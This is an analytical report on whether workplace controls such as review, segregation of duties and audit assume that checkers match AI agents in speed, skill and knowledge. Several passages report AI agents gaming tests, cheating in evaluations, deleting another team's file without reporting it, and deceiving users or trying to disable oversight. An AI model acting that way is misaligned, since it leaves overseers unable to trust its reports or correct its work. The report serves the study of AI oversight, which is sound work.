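# Capability parity between workers and their checkers: an assumption of organizational controls, tested by AI agents

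## How organizational controls work and what they assume about the checker

Organizational controls are the arrangements a company, public agency or hospital uses to keep its staff honest and their work accurate. Most of them require someone other than the author of the work to look at it. For example, a manager approves a payment that a clerk prepared, an engineer reads a colleague's code before it goes live, and an outside accountant tests the year's books. In this report, the worker is the person or system that does the work, and the checker is the person or system that reviews, approves, audits or monitors it.

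Organizations developed these arrangements for people, and a human checker can usually follow what a human worker did and keep up with the pace. An AI agent is a program, now built on a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. It may produce work faster than anyone can read it, or know more about the task than the person who signs it off. It therefore matters how much ordinary controls depend on the checker being roughly as capable as the worker, and judging that requires understanding how the controls work.

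### The main controls

*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, sets out the usual controls for American federal agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits those agencies for Congress, issues the rulebook and keeps it in line with the framework private companies use, so little in it is specific to government.

Segregation of duties means splitting a task so that no one worker can both carry it out and approve or record it. Under GAO's Green Book, different people authorize a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the cash or goods. A clerk who can add names to the supplier list but cannot release money needs an accomplice to pay a made-up supplier. GAO acknowledges that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees may collude.

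With second-person approval, an action waits until someone with the authority to refuse it agrees. Riskier transactions may need agreement from several levels of management. The approver often sees only a summary, such as an amount, a purpose and a name. Approval therefore takes little effort, but it can easily turn into rubber-stamping, which is approving work without judging it independently.

In expert review, a checker trained in the field reads the work itself, such as code, a contract or an engineering drawing, and decides whether it is right. GAO expects staff to authorize, document and test each change to a computer system, and someone independent to review it.

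In a reconciliation, someone compares two records of the same events, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement, and investigates every difference. This person does not need to know why the company made a payment, only that the two records should agree. Reconciliation finds missing, duplicated and misrecorded transactions, but not improper payments that both records show correctly.

Auditors mostly check work after it is done. They examine a selection of it and also test whether the other controls operate. Internal auditors are employees who sit outside the department they examine, while external auditors come from an independent firm. GAO argues for using both because reviewers with no responsibility for an activity can judge it more objectively.

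Some of these controls act before the harm and others after it. GAO calls the first preventive and the second detective, and advises managers to consider preventive controls first. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a similar line for AI systems. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for review afterwards or for policy set from above. They add that oversight meant to prevent a failure still needs some control to act through, such as a way to stop the machine when an alarm sounds.

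Checks also deter, since a worker who expects scrutiny may not try anything, but the subject here is whether they detect.

### Three steps in any check

Whatever its form, a check has to get through three steps before it does any good. Somebody must examine the faulty item. Having examined it, the checker must recognize the fault. Then somebody must stop or reverse it before it does its harm. Each step has its own chance of success, given that the one before it succeeded:

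chance of stopping a fault = coverage × detection rate × timely response

Coverage is the share of faulty items that the checker examines. The detection rate is the chance that the checker recognizes the fault in an examined item. Timely response is the chance that a recognized fault is stopped or reversed in time. Because each figure takes the previous step as given, the multiplication is exact even if the steps are not independent.

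Suppose a team produces 50 items a day and its reviewers can read all 50, so coverage is 1. The reviewers recognize 70% of faults, and the organization acts on 90% of those soon enough. The chance of stopping a fault is then 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Even with this respectable check, 37 of every 100 faulty items get through: reviewers miss 30, and the organization doesn't act in time on another 7.

The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so an organization that reads only a fifth of its faulty items stops at most a fifth of the faults, however good its reviewers are. The detection rate is harder to measure than coverage. A manager can count the items that reviewers signed, but a missed fault looks exactly like a sound item until something goes wrong. Manheim and Homewood describe the extreme case, a person whose job is to approve a decision that a computer has already made, as "a veneer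 of human oversight" on an automated process. Coverage in that case is complete on paper, but the detection rate may be close to zero.

Coverage in the formula is the share of faulty items that are checked, which can differ from the share of all items checked. A department that reads nine files in ten has coverage of 0.9 only if faulty files are as likely as the others to be read, and a worker who knows which files go unread can make the true figure far lower. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless, so a claimed rate is informative only when reported with the number of sound items the same reviewer rejects.

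The last factor, timely correction, gets the least attention in everyday discussion of review. According to GAO's Green Book, a detective control is only as effective as the corrective action is timely. A bank that notices a wrong transfer the same afternoon can often recall it. If it notices after the recipient has emptied the account, the control has failed even though it detected the error.

### Capability parity

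Capability parity means that the checker roughly matches the worker in speed, skill at the task, and knowledge of the particular case. The match does not have to be exact, since a person can edit a novel without being able to write one.

If reviewers can check work about as fast as workers produce it, an organization can have all of it reviewed. In some trades the checker is faster, as when a code reviewer reads faster than the author writes. Fast review also lets the organization respond to faults sooner, and a fault found within an hour is easier to undo than one found after a month of further work that depends on it.

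The detection rate depends on the checker's skill. A reviewer who could not have done the calculation may still notice an absurd total, but will probably miss a subtle error in the method. Checking more of the work does not fix this, because someone who cannot tell a sound proof from a broken one can read every proof and still approve all the broken ones.

Knowledge of the case, as distinct from skill, also improves the detection rate. A highly trained accountant may find nothing wrong with an invoice for a delivery that never happened, because the form, the amounts and the tax are all in order, but a warehouse worker with no accounting training knows that no truck came. This knowledge also helps with the response, because correcting a bad item requires knowing what else depended on it.

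Skill is also easier to obtain than knowledge of the case. An organization can hire specialists to audit specialists, but whoever did the work holds most of that knowledge. The checker often gets it from the worker's own account, from the files the worker chose to keep, or from a log. Manheim and Homewood argue that auditing logs for past errors helps only if the procedure can identify what happened. A complete record that the checker cannot interpret covers more of the work but does little to help detect problems.

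### The auditors' formula

Auditors have their own way of writing this down, older and more official. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or a fraud large enough to matter to those who rely on them. Textbooks write it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone an item is to misstatement before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it. The current American standard is *AS 1101* (2010), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. It requires the auditor to reduce audit risk to "an appropriately low level". An audit under the standard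 provides reasonable assurance that the accounts are right, but not a guarantee.

The two formulas are linked by control risk, the share of faults that the company's own check misses. The team in the example stops 0.63 of faults, so its control risk is 0.37. If the inherent risk is 0.5 and the auditor wants an audit risk of 0.05, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.37), or about 0.27. The auditor therefore has to catch about 73% of the misstatements that get past the company's check. (These figures are illustrative. In practice, auditors mostly grade the risks in words.) If the company's reviewers become half as good at recognizing faults, their detection rate falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and control risk rises to about 0.69. The auditor must then catch roughly 85% to keep audit risk at 0.05.

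The formula has no separate term for the auditor's competence, which is part of detection risk. According to PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 8*, the same standard under its older number, the auditor lowers that risk through the "nature, timing, and extent" of the procedures. Extent is how many items the auditor tests, or coverage. Nature is which tests he chooses and what they can reveal, so he must understand the business well enough to choose them and interpret the results. If he does not understand the transactions, testing more of them does not improve his chance of recognizing a fault in any one of them.

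Another difficulty with multiplying the terms is that the misstatements that reach the auditor are the ones the company's reviewers missed, which are likely to be harder to spot than average. An auditor with much the same training as the reviewers will tend to miss them too. The product is still correct if detection risk means the risk of missing these remaining misstatements, but an auditor who estimates it from his record on ordinary errors will underestimate the risk. If the reviewers miss misstatements because they lack some capability, the auditor may lack it too, just when the formula calls for a better auditor.

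### How much of the assumption is written down

Some standards state the competence and care they expect of people, including checkers. In the Green Book, competence "requires relevant knowledge, skills, and abilities", which people gain largely through professional experience, training and certifications. Managers must evaluate whether their staff have it. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the US securities regulator, says that PCAOB standards require auditors to exercise due professional care, including "appropriate levels of professional skepticism". Under PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13*, the auditor should obtain "more persuasive audit evidence the higher the auditor's assessment of risk". Under US rules, the knowledge and skill of the people on an engagement should also rise with that risk. Manheim and Homewood cite ISO 37000, an international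 standard on the governance of organizations, under which whoever provides oversight must understand enough for the oversight to be meaningful. For an AI system, they take this to include understanding its inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change.

These texts describe a checker who is competent enough for the role. GAO defines competence as "the capability to carry out assigned responsibilities", a standard set by the job. None of these passages requires the checker to be as capable as the worker. Among people, competence for the role and parity with the worker amount to nearly the same thing, because workers and checkers tend to have similar training. A person qualified to review tax returns, for example, is unlikely to face a preparer many times more able. With a different sort of worker, a reviewer might hold every certificate the role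 requires and still be unable to follow the work.

Speed appears mainly as a staffing problem, and hardly at all as a quality of the checker. GAO warns that excessive pressure can lead personnel to cut corners, and suggests rebalancing workloads or adding resources, which is sensible where another reviewer or two would close the gap. More generally, the Green Book requires managers to reassess their controls when conditions change significantly, since controls that worked before may no longer be effective. This gives managers grounds to ask about parity before putting an AI agent to work, but the text does not specify how large a gap is too large.

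### Work that is built to pass

The faults discussed so far are accidental. A tired clerk who transposes two digits does nothing to make the error harder for a reviewer to find. Specification gaming, by contrast, means meeting the letter of a task or test while missing what its author wanted. A programmer asked to make a failing test pass can repair the program, or can game the test by writing code that recognizes it and returns the expected answer. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

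When a worker games a check, the output is shaped to meet the reviewer's criteria, so a detection rate of 0.7 measured on honest mistakes is a poor guide to how often the reviewer will catch problems in it. The gamed test has a detection rate of zero by construction, and a human reviewer who relies on its result will miss the same problems. The checker's skill and knowledge of the case then matter more than usual, because the checker has to judge whether the work serves the purpose behind the criteria.

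Agents do this without being told to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen a teammate do so. Where agents could read one another's submissions, 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. So a timely response to one faulty item may not prevent the same fault in the next if other workers can still read the rejected work.

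Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the current measure of how common the behavior is across models. The AI security company launched it in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the range, with 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

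The intervals around these numbers are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order among the best models is uncertain, though the gap between the best and the worst is clear. These rates may well not carry over to the team with 50 items a day, but if they did, the lowest would mean one gamed item every two or three days and the highest about 31 a day.

These rates bear on what auditors call inherent risk, the risk of faults before anyone checks the work. They don't measure how many of those faults a reviewer would catch. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and were looking for cheating. Efroni goes further and plants detectable exploits in the tasks so that a program can count how often agents use them, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting the behavior. Someone reviewing ordinary work has no planted exploits to look for.

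## The argument that controls built for people will also hold AI agents

Employers have always given work to people who might be careless, self-serving or dishonest. A journalist, two computer scientists and an economist have argued that the controls that made this tolerable will make AI agents tolerable too. Their arguments rest on different premises, some of which depend on capability parity much more than others.

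### Delegating to workers who may be disloyal

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the argument most directly in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI in 2025. He was responding to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors, who had warned a year earlier that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than people, organizations may have to cut back on human checking or lose to competitors that do.

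Lee had run into a small version of this while testing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He had to approve potentially harmful commands one at a time, often without understanding what they were for. He got tired of this and gave blanket permission for many of the common ones. In terms of the three-step formula, his detection rate was low, and his coverage was high until he gave blanket permission.

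Lee concludes that approving each step is the wrong control. If an agent can reach only the files its task requires (least privilege), the damage it can do is limited, however many commands it runs. He thinks this principle suits software better than staff. An employee does many different things in a week, so tight limits on access get in the way. An organization can instead start a fresh copy of an agent for each task, isolate it in its own workspace, and delete it if the result is poor.

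Other controls apply once the work leaves the workspace. Software companies already record every change so that they can undo it. They also run automatic tests, have an experienced developer read the code, and release it to a few users first. Lee sees a similar order in most high-stakes decisions, where somebody writes a proposal, others review it, and nobody carries it out until the review is done.

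In his best example, an agent draws a perfect blueprint for a factory in five minutes. Building the factory still takes months or years, so a month of review adds relatively little delay, and the reviewers don't need to match the agent's speed. The same reasoning is weaker for a payment or a message to a customer, which takes effect as soon as someone releases it. It also assumes that proposals arrive slowly, since a board that can spend a month reviewing one factory can't do the same for 400.

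The difference in skill is harder to dismiss. Lee expects decision-makers to insist on proposals that people can understand, and to reject the excuse that a superhuman AI's work is too sophisticated for them. He adds that people will always have something to contribute, because good decisions depend on context and values as well as intelligence. For example, a chief executive reviewing a proposal may realize that she left an important goal out of her instructions, or may know something relevant from a private conversation with a customer.

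In that respect the reviewer does know more than the worker. Her knowledge helps her see that the proposed factory isn't the one she wants, but it doesn't help her see that a load-bearing wall is too thin, even if the proposal is easy to read.

Lee allows for dishonest agents, so the cheating that Gray Swan and Vaid measured in 2026 doesn't refute his argument. He discusses tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gave models conflicting goals and found that some deceived their users or tried to disable oversight. He replies that organizations have long experience with schemers in positions of authority.

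Lee does assume a limit on how capable the agents become. Near the end of the essay he writes that he doesn't "really believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence". A reader objected in the comments that the whole argument depends on this assumption and that Lee should have stated it first. The reader pointed out that a sealed workspace works only if the agent can't break out, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving. The reviewer's ability matters a great deal for resisting persuasion but hardly matters for preventing a breakout, which depends on how capable the agent is compared with whoever built the barrier.

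On competition, Lee observes that banks and hospitals could already be much more productive with less review, but they keep it because a serious mistake would hurt them more than the saved time would help. He concedes that a video game startup might skip formal code review. The speed gap affects this tradeoff, because the faster the agent, the more an organization gains by dropping review.

### Checkers who use AI themselves

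Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that control is much more tractable if AI systems will not be "meaningfully more capable than humans acting with AI assistance".

This is a parity premise, but the checker is a person equipped with AI. That makes it easier to defend, because progress in AI improves the checker's tools along with the worker. But the checker then depends on those tools, and if she accepts an assistant's verdict on work she can't follow, she is only as good a checker as the assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this already happens in chess, where a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They also consider speed irrelevant in most areas. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear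 reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

Like Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that requiring approval for every action will work. They argue that in most settings it removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor wins. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a mixture of audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs, limited access and reversible actions. Some of these controls require little skill from the checker, but an audit can require a great deal.

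Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to explain why safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it used information that wouldn't be available when a prediction was needed. Internal validation had good coverage but a poor detection rate, even though the tool was far simpler than a current AI agent.

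### A prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also offered a way to test their premise. They argued that in many fields chance limits performance, and skilled people have nearly reached that limit, so AI has little room to do better. They gave two examples, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

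Forecasting and persuasion both matter to review. Anyone who approves a plan is predicting what will happen if it goes ahead, and an agent that could argue people into bad approvals would defeat the check altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to existing tests of persuasion because the people in them had little to lose. In one test, the largest stake was a £20 bonus that would go to charity.

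Forecasting has had a better test. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative number means that the professionals won:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
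|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so only the best bots have caught up. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

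Robert de Neufville, a writer who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they now come close. He reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on its own benchmark, and that in August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

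Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull ahead of trained people has held so far against the professional team, though narrowly. It is still unclear whether they are right that skilled people are already close to the limit set by chance. If they are, the bots should level off around zero. If the bots go on to win by clear margins, the limit is further away than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

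The margin of safety has shrunk. In mid-2025, a reviewer who forecast as well as a professional could expect to judge a plan's consequences better than the best bots. By the summer of 2026, she could expect to do only about as well as they did, and most reviewers are not professional forecasters.

### The position in 2026

Narayanan restates the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote that he published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He says the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He compares knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. An operator doesn't need the crane's strength to see that a load is swinging toward a wall. Seeing the equivalent in a large program takes expertise, and Narayanan says AI is not compressing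 the work of understanding code deeply enough to be accountable for it.

He also reports that agents' reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while their accuracy rose sharply. An agent that is right 70% of the time may succeed on the same tasks every time, or it may fail unpredictably on any task. Reviewers can concentrate on the weak spots of the first kind of agent, but they have to check everything the second kind does, which takes a lot of work.

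By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were arguing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change limits the effect on society. They want a broad set of defenses against AI risks, centered on resilience, the most neglected of them.

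This is consistent with the 2025 essay, which already favored resilience, but it is quite different from claiming that existing controls are sufficient without changes. Resilience also appeals to anyone worried about parity, because an organization that can absorb a failure and recover doesn't depend on a reviewer having recognized the fault beforehand.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. If this pattern lasts, the parity problem is smaller, because agents would be furthest ahead on work that a test can check in place of an expert, and experts could still judge the rest. But a test can replace an expert only if the worker doesn't game it, and Vaid's agents often gamed their tests.

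### Why a cleverer agent might be no worse

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson draws on the economic theory of principals and agents. A principal pays another person, the agent, to act on his or her behalf. When the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may be able to earn more than it would take to get the work done. Economists call this surplus an agency rent.

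A small example shows where the rent comes from. An owner hires a manager for a project worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80% of the time if the manager takes care and 40% if he doesn't, and taking care costs him effort that he values at 10. If the owner could watch him, she would pay 10 for care and keep 80 − 10 = 70 on average. She sees only the outcome, so she offers a bonus for success, large enough to make care worth his while:

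0.8 × bonus − 10 ≥ 0.4 × bonus, so bonus ≥ 25

With a bonus of 25 she pays 20 on average and keeps 60. The manager receives 20 for effort that cost him 10, and the other 10 is his agency rent. (The owner can't fine him for failure in this example. If she could, or if rival managers were willing to pay for the post, the rent would shrink.)

The manager already works out his own advantage without error, and he costs the owner only 10 out of a possible 70. Making him more intelligent changes nothing, because he has no cleverer option. Hanson makes the same point about the literature as a whole, arguing that economists typically assume perfectly rational agents, that their models typically produce modest rents, and that they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal.

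Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints, and some seek influence until people lose control. Hanson took this to mean that rents would grow so fast that more capable agents would leave people worse off. He instead expects losses to grow roughly in step with gains. In an earlier post, *An Outside View of AI Control*, he describes agency costs as mostly waste and cushy jobs, with people still getting more of what they want over time. When control fails, he expects the harm to be mostly local, as when investors lose money in a firm that let an AI make its key decisions.

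Christiano answered that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, and that the greater damage comes later, when AI systems use what they have accumulated to gain influence over the future. Rents measure only what the principal loses on the job, so they leave out what the agent does with the proceeds.

Hanson's list of what makes agents difficult is more useful here than his remark about intelligence. Hanson writes that agency relations get harder when more of the agent's information and actions are hidden from the principal and from other agents, when outcomes are noisy, when agents are more unique, and when they can coordinate more easily. The list doesn't include intelligence, but a more capable agent may well have more that is hidden, since an employer can watch every step and still not know what the step is for, as happened to Lee with Claude Code. Hanson sets this possibility aside with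 the phrase "all else equal."

Segregation of duties works only if accomplices are hard to find. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite studies in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and warn that copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes. They also note, in Hanson's favor, that most people dislike work, whereas designers may be able to build agents with no motive to shirk. But nobody can be sure what a given AI agent is optimizing.

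### An action the owner had not thought of

The owner in the example knew everything that the manager could do. Suppose now that he has a third option, which she doesn't know about. For effort that he values at 2, he can neglect the project and make it look like a success whatever happens. He then collects the bonus of 25 every time and clears 23, compared with 10 for honest care. The project succeeds only 40% of the time, so the owner keeps 40 − 25 = 15 on average. She would have done better to pay no bonus, expect carelessness and keep 40. The bonus fails because of the option she didn't know about, since the manager is no more rational than before.

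The vast majority of principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The modest rents in these models are therefore weak evidence about a worker whose employer can't foresee what it might do. A few models have an unaware principal, but their results follow almost directly from the hidden action the modeler chooses to include, as in the example.

Papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent are rarer still. An extensive search in 2020, which included asking several contract theorists, found only two. Hanson can fairly say that researchers have not found smarter agents to be more dangerous, but hardly any of them have studied agents who are smarter than their employers.

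Hanson replied that real employers are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had plenty of reason to include unawareness in their models if omitting it missed a large part of real agency problems. He argued that critics must either claim that unawareness of AI is of a very different type or scale from the ordinary kind, or accept that modeling unawareness would be a useful contribution and do that work. He also said that he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents, but had put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

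Only the question of scale matters for parity. When a human manager deceives an employer, another manager or an accountant could usually have warned the employer how such tricks work. An AI agent might find a trick that nobody the employer could ask would recognize. Experience with human agents can't show how often that will happen.

### Child employers

Hanson also imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage the kingdom. He argues it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with a more capable agent, or worst of all with the most capable ones, and he suspects the opposite.

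In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong added that advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too.

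These cases show that an agent can ruin a principal completely, which seldom happens in the economic models, but they don't show that the gap in ability was the cause. As a commenter pointed out, that would require knowing whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones, and Armstrong doesn't make that comparison.

His broader point doesn't depend on the comparison. Economists mostly study settings where courts, rivals and regulators punish serious abuse, and their models usually assume someone will enforce the contract. Armstrong argues that Hanson's conclusion depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI agents as well. One answer is that people would stop using agents they couldn't hold to an agreement. That works only if they discover the problem early enough and can still stop.

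Enforcement also requires someone to punish. Hadfield and Koh observe that the legal institutions behind markets were "built by and for human agents", who have registered identities, records, and assets that a court can seize. AI agents lack these. A law could make a registered person responsible for everything an agent does, but few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control.

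Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI safety, imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult as chief executive. The child can interview candidates or set them a trial task, but has no trusted adult to help judge the results. A candidate who wants the money can impress the child as much as one who means well.

The main difference between the two stories is whether the child has capable help. A young monarch's court contains people as able as the regent, and some of them would gain by exposing him. They may protect a child who could never detect the regent's misconduct alone, although Edward V had such a court and still lost his throne. Cotra's child has no such help. For an organization that employs AI agents, the equivalent of the court would be an expert, an auditor or another AI system able to follow the agent's work, even if the manager who approves it can't.

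The table sets out the premises behind these arguments and the kind of parity each one needs.

| Premise | Does it need parity? | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access contains the agent | Not with the reviewer, but the barrier must withstand the agent | Skill of those who build the barrier |
| Reviewers can tell a sound proposal from a faulty one | Yes, unless a reliable test can settle it | Skill and knowledge of the case |
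| Review can finish before the work takes effect | Only where work takes effect quickly or arrives in volume | Speed |
| Staged release exposes faults in time | No, if faults show early and the organization can undo them | None |
| Competition leaves room for review | Indirectly, since a wider gap makes review more costly | Speed |
| People using AI remain about as capable as AI | Yes, this is parity with an assisted checker | Skill |
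| Agents cannot talk people into harmful approvals | Yes | Skill at persuading and at resisting persuasion |
| More intelligent agents do not earn much larger rents | Not in intelligence, but the principal must know what the agent can do | Knowledge of the case |
| Institutions or rivals catch and punish abuse | Yes, but the match can be someone other than the employer | Skill and knowledge of the case |

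## How evenly matched human workers and checkers have been

Lee and Hanson are both reassured by employers' long experience with disloyal staff. That experience is good evidence about a highly capable AI agent only if some of those staff were more capable than their checkers and the controls still worked. If human fraudsters are usually no more skilled than the people who check them, most of the evidence comes from controls that worked when workers and checkers were roughly matched.

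Nobody has compared the skill of offenders and checkers across a large set of frauds. There is a theoretical reason to expect the checker to know at least as much as the worker. In a few studies and well-documented failures, the gap between them was wide enough to see its effect.

### Why the more knowledgeable person tends to sit above

The economist Luis Garicano gave the standard explanation in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). A few of the problems that come up at work are common, and many are rare. Learning to solve a problem takes effort, and so does asking someone else. In Garicano's model, the most efficient arrangement is for production workers to learn the common problems and pass the rest to a specialist, who learns the rarer ones. The specialist passes any problems they can't solve up another level.

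Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a share q of them. Each question takes up a fraction h of the manager's day, whether or not she knows the answer. One manager can then serve

workers per manager = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − q))

If workers each face one problem a day and solve 80% of them, an expert who takes a tenth of a day to answer a question can serve 50 workers. If she knows the answers to another 15% of problems, the group solves 95%. Without her, all 50 workers would have to learn things that each would use about once a week. Fewer problems reach each higher level, so fewer people are needed there, and the organization forms a pyramid with the rarest knowledge at the top. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a later survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, describes the empirical work on such models as still new but supportive so far.

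This gives some reason to expect that a reviewer who is also the boss can follow difficult work. But Garicano's managers help their workers rather than check them. A problem reaches the manager because the worker knows he can't solve it and has no reason to hide it. A fault that the worker hides or doesn't notice doesn't reach the manager this way.

In the 2000 model, people at different levels also know different things. Managers learn to handle the exceptions and don't need to learn the routine work. A head of accounts may be the only person who can settle an unusual question about a lease, but may not have entered a supplier's invoice for fifteen years, so the clerk knows more about routine invoices.

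The ordering also depends on the expense of teaching each person separately. A firm teaches rare knowledge to one manager because teaching it to 50 people would cost 50 times as much. But every copy of an AI agent has the same training, so this reason for expecting the more knowledgeable party to rank higher doesn't apply to AI agents.

### Who catches fraud and who commits it

The largest collection of fraud cases is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Each participating examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which someone cheated their own organization. This produced 2,402 usable cases.

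Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal auditors found 15%, managers reviewing work 13%, and external auditors about 2%, so the people whose job was to review the work found roughly 30% in total. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and outsiders such as customers and suppliers supplied about a third. Someone giving a tip may need no accounting skill, like the warehouse worker who knew that no truck came.

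These are shares of the frauds that came to light, so they aren't detection rates. The figure for external auditors is low partly because they look for material misstatements, and many of these frauds were far too small to be material.

Losses rise steeply with the offender's rank, as ACFE's medians show:

| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
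| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

By these medians, an executive's fraud costs nine and a half times as much as an ordinary employee's. Executives take money about 3.3 times as fast, and their frauds last about 2.9 times as long. The speed probably has little to do with skill, because an executive can authorize larger sums. The longer duration is more relevant to parity, but its cause is also unclear. An executive may know where the controls are weak, or subordinates may be afraid to ask questions.

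Andi McNeal, who co-wrote ACFE's previous edition, gives both explanations in ASIS International's *Beyond Bankman-Fried* (2024). She says that people at the top can override controls, know the business and its weak points, and have others' trust. Higher rank therefore brings both authority and knowledge, and the figures can't separate the two.

Education is a slightly better proxy for skill. The median loss was $55,000 when the offender had at most a high school education, $145,000 with a university degree, and $234,000 with a postgraduate degree. But better-educated people also get jobs with more access, which is how ACFE explains the pattern. Comparing people of the same rank with different schooling would be more informative.

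The larger problem is that the sample includes only frauds that somebody detected, fully investigated and traced to a culprit. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) describes its cases as a "miniscule percentage" of all occupational fraud, and the missing ones may well be different. Suppose that people no more skilled than their checkers commit 800 of 1,000 frauds, and the checkers catch half of these. More skilled people commit the other 200, and the checkers catch a tenth. Investigators would then see 400 frauds from the first group and 20 from the second, so the more skilled offenders would commit 20% of the frauds but make up less than 5% of the cases.

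A fraud examiner may be right that most of the fraudsters she has met were no cleverer than she is, but she probably hasn't met the ones who were never caught.

### Auditors who do not ask

Controlled studies avoid this problem because the researcher knows what there was to find. G. Bradley Bennett and Richard Hatfield ran one on junior auditors, which the International Federation of Accountants summarizes in *The Impact of the Social Mismatch between Young Staff Auditors*. Auditors in their first two years are typically in their early twenties and spend much of their time questioning finance staff who know far more about the business than they do.

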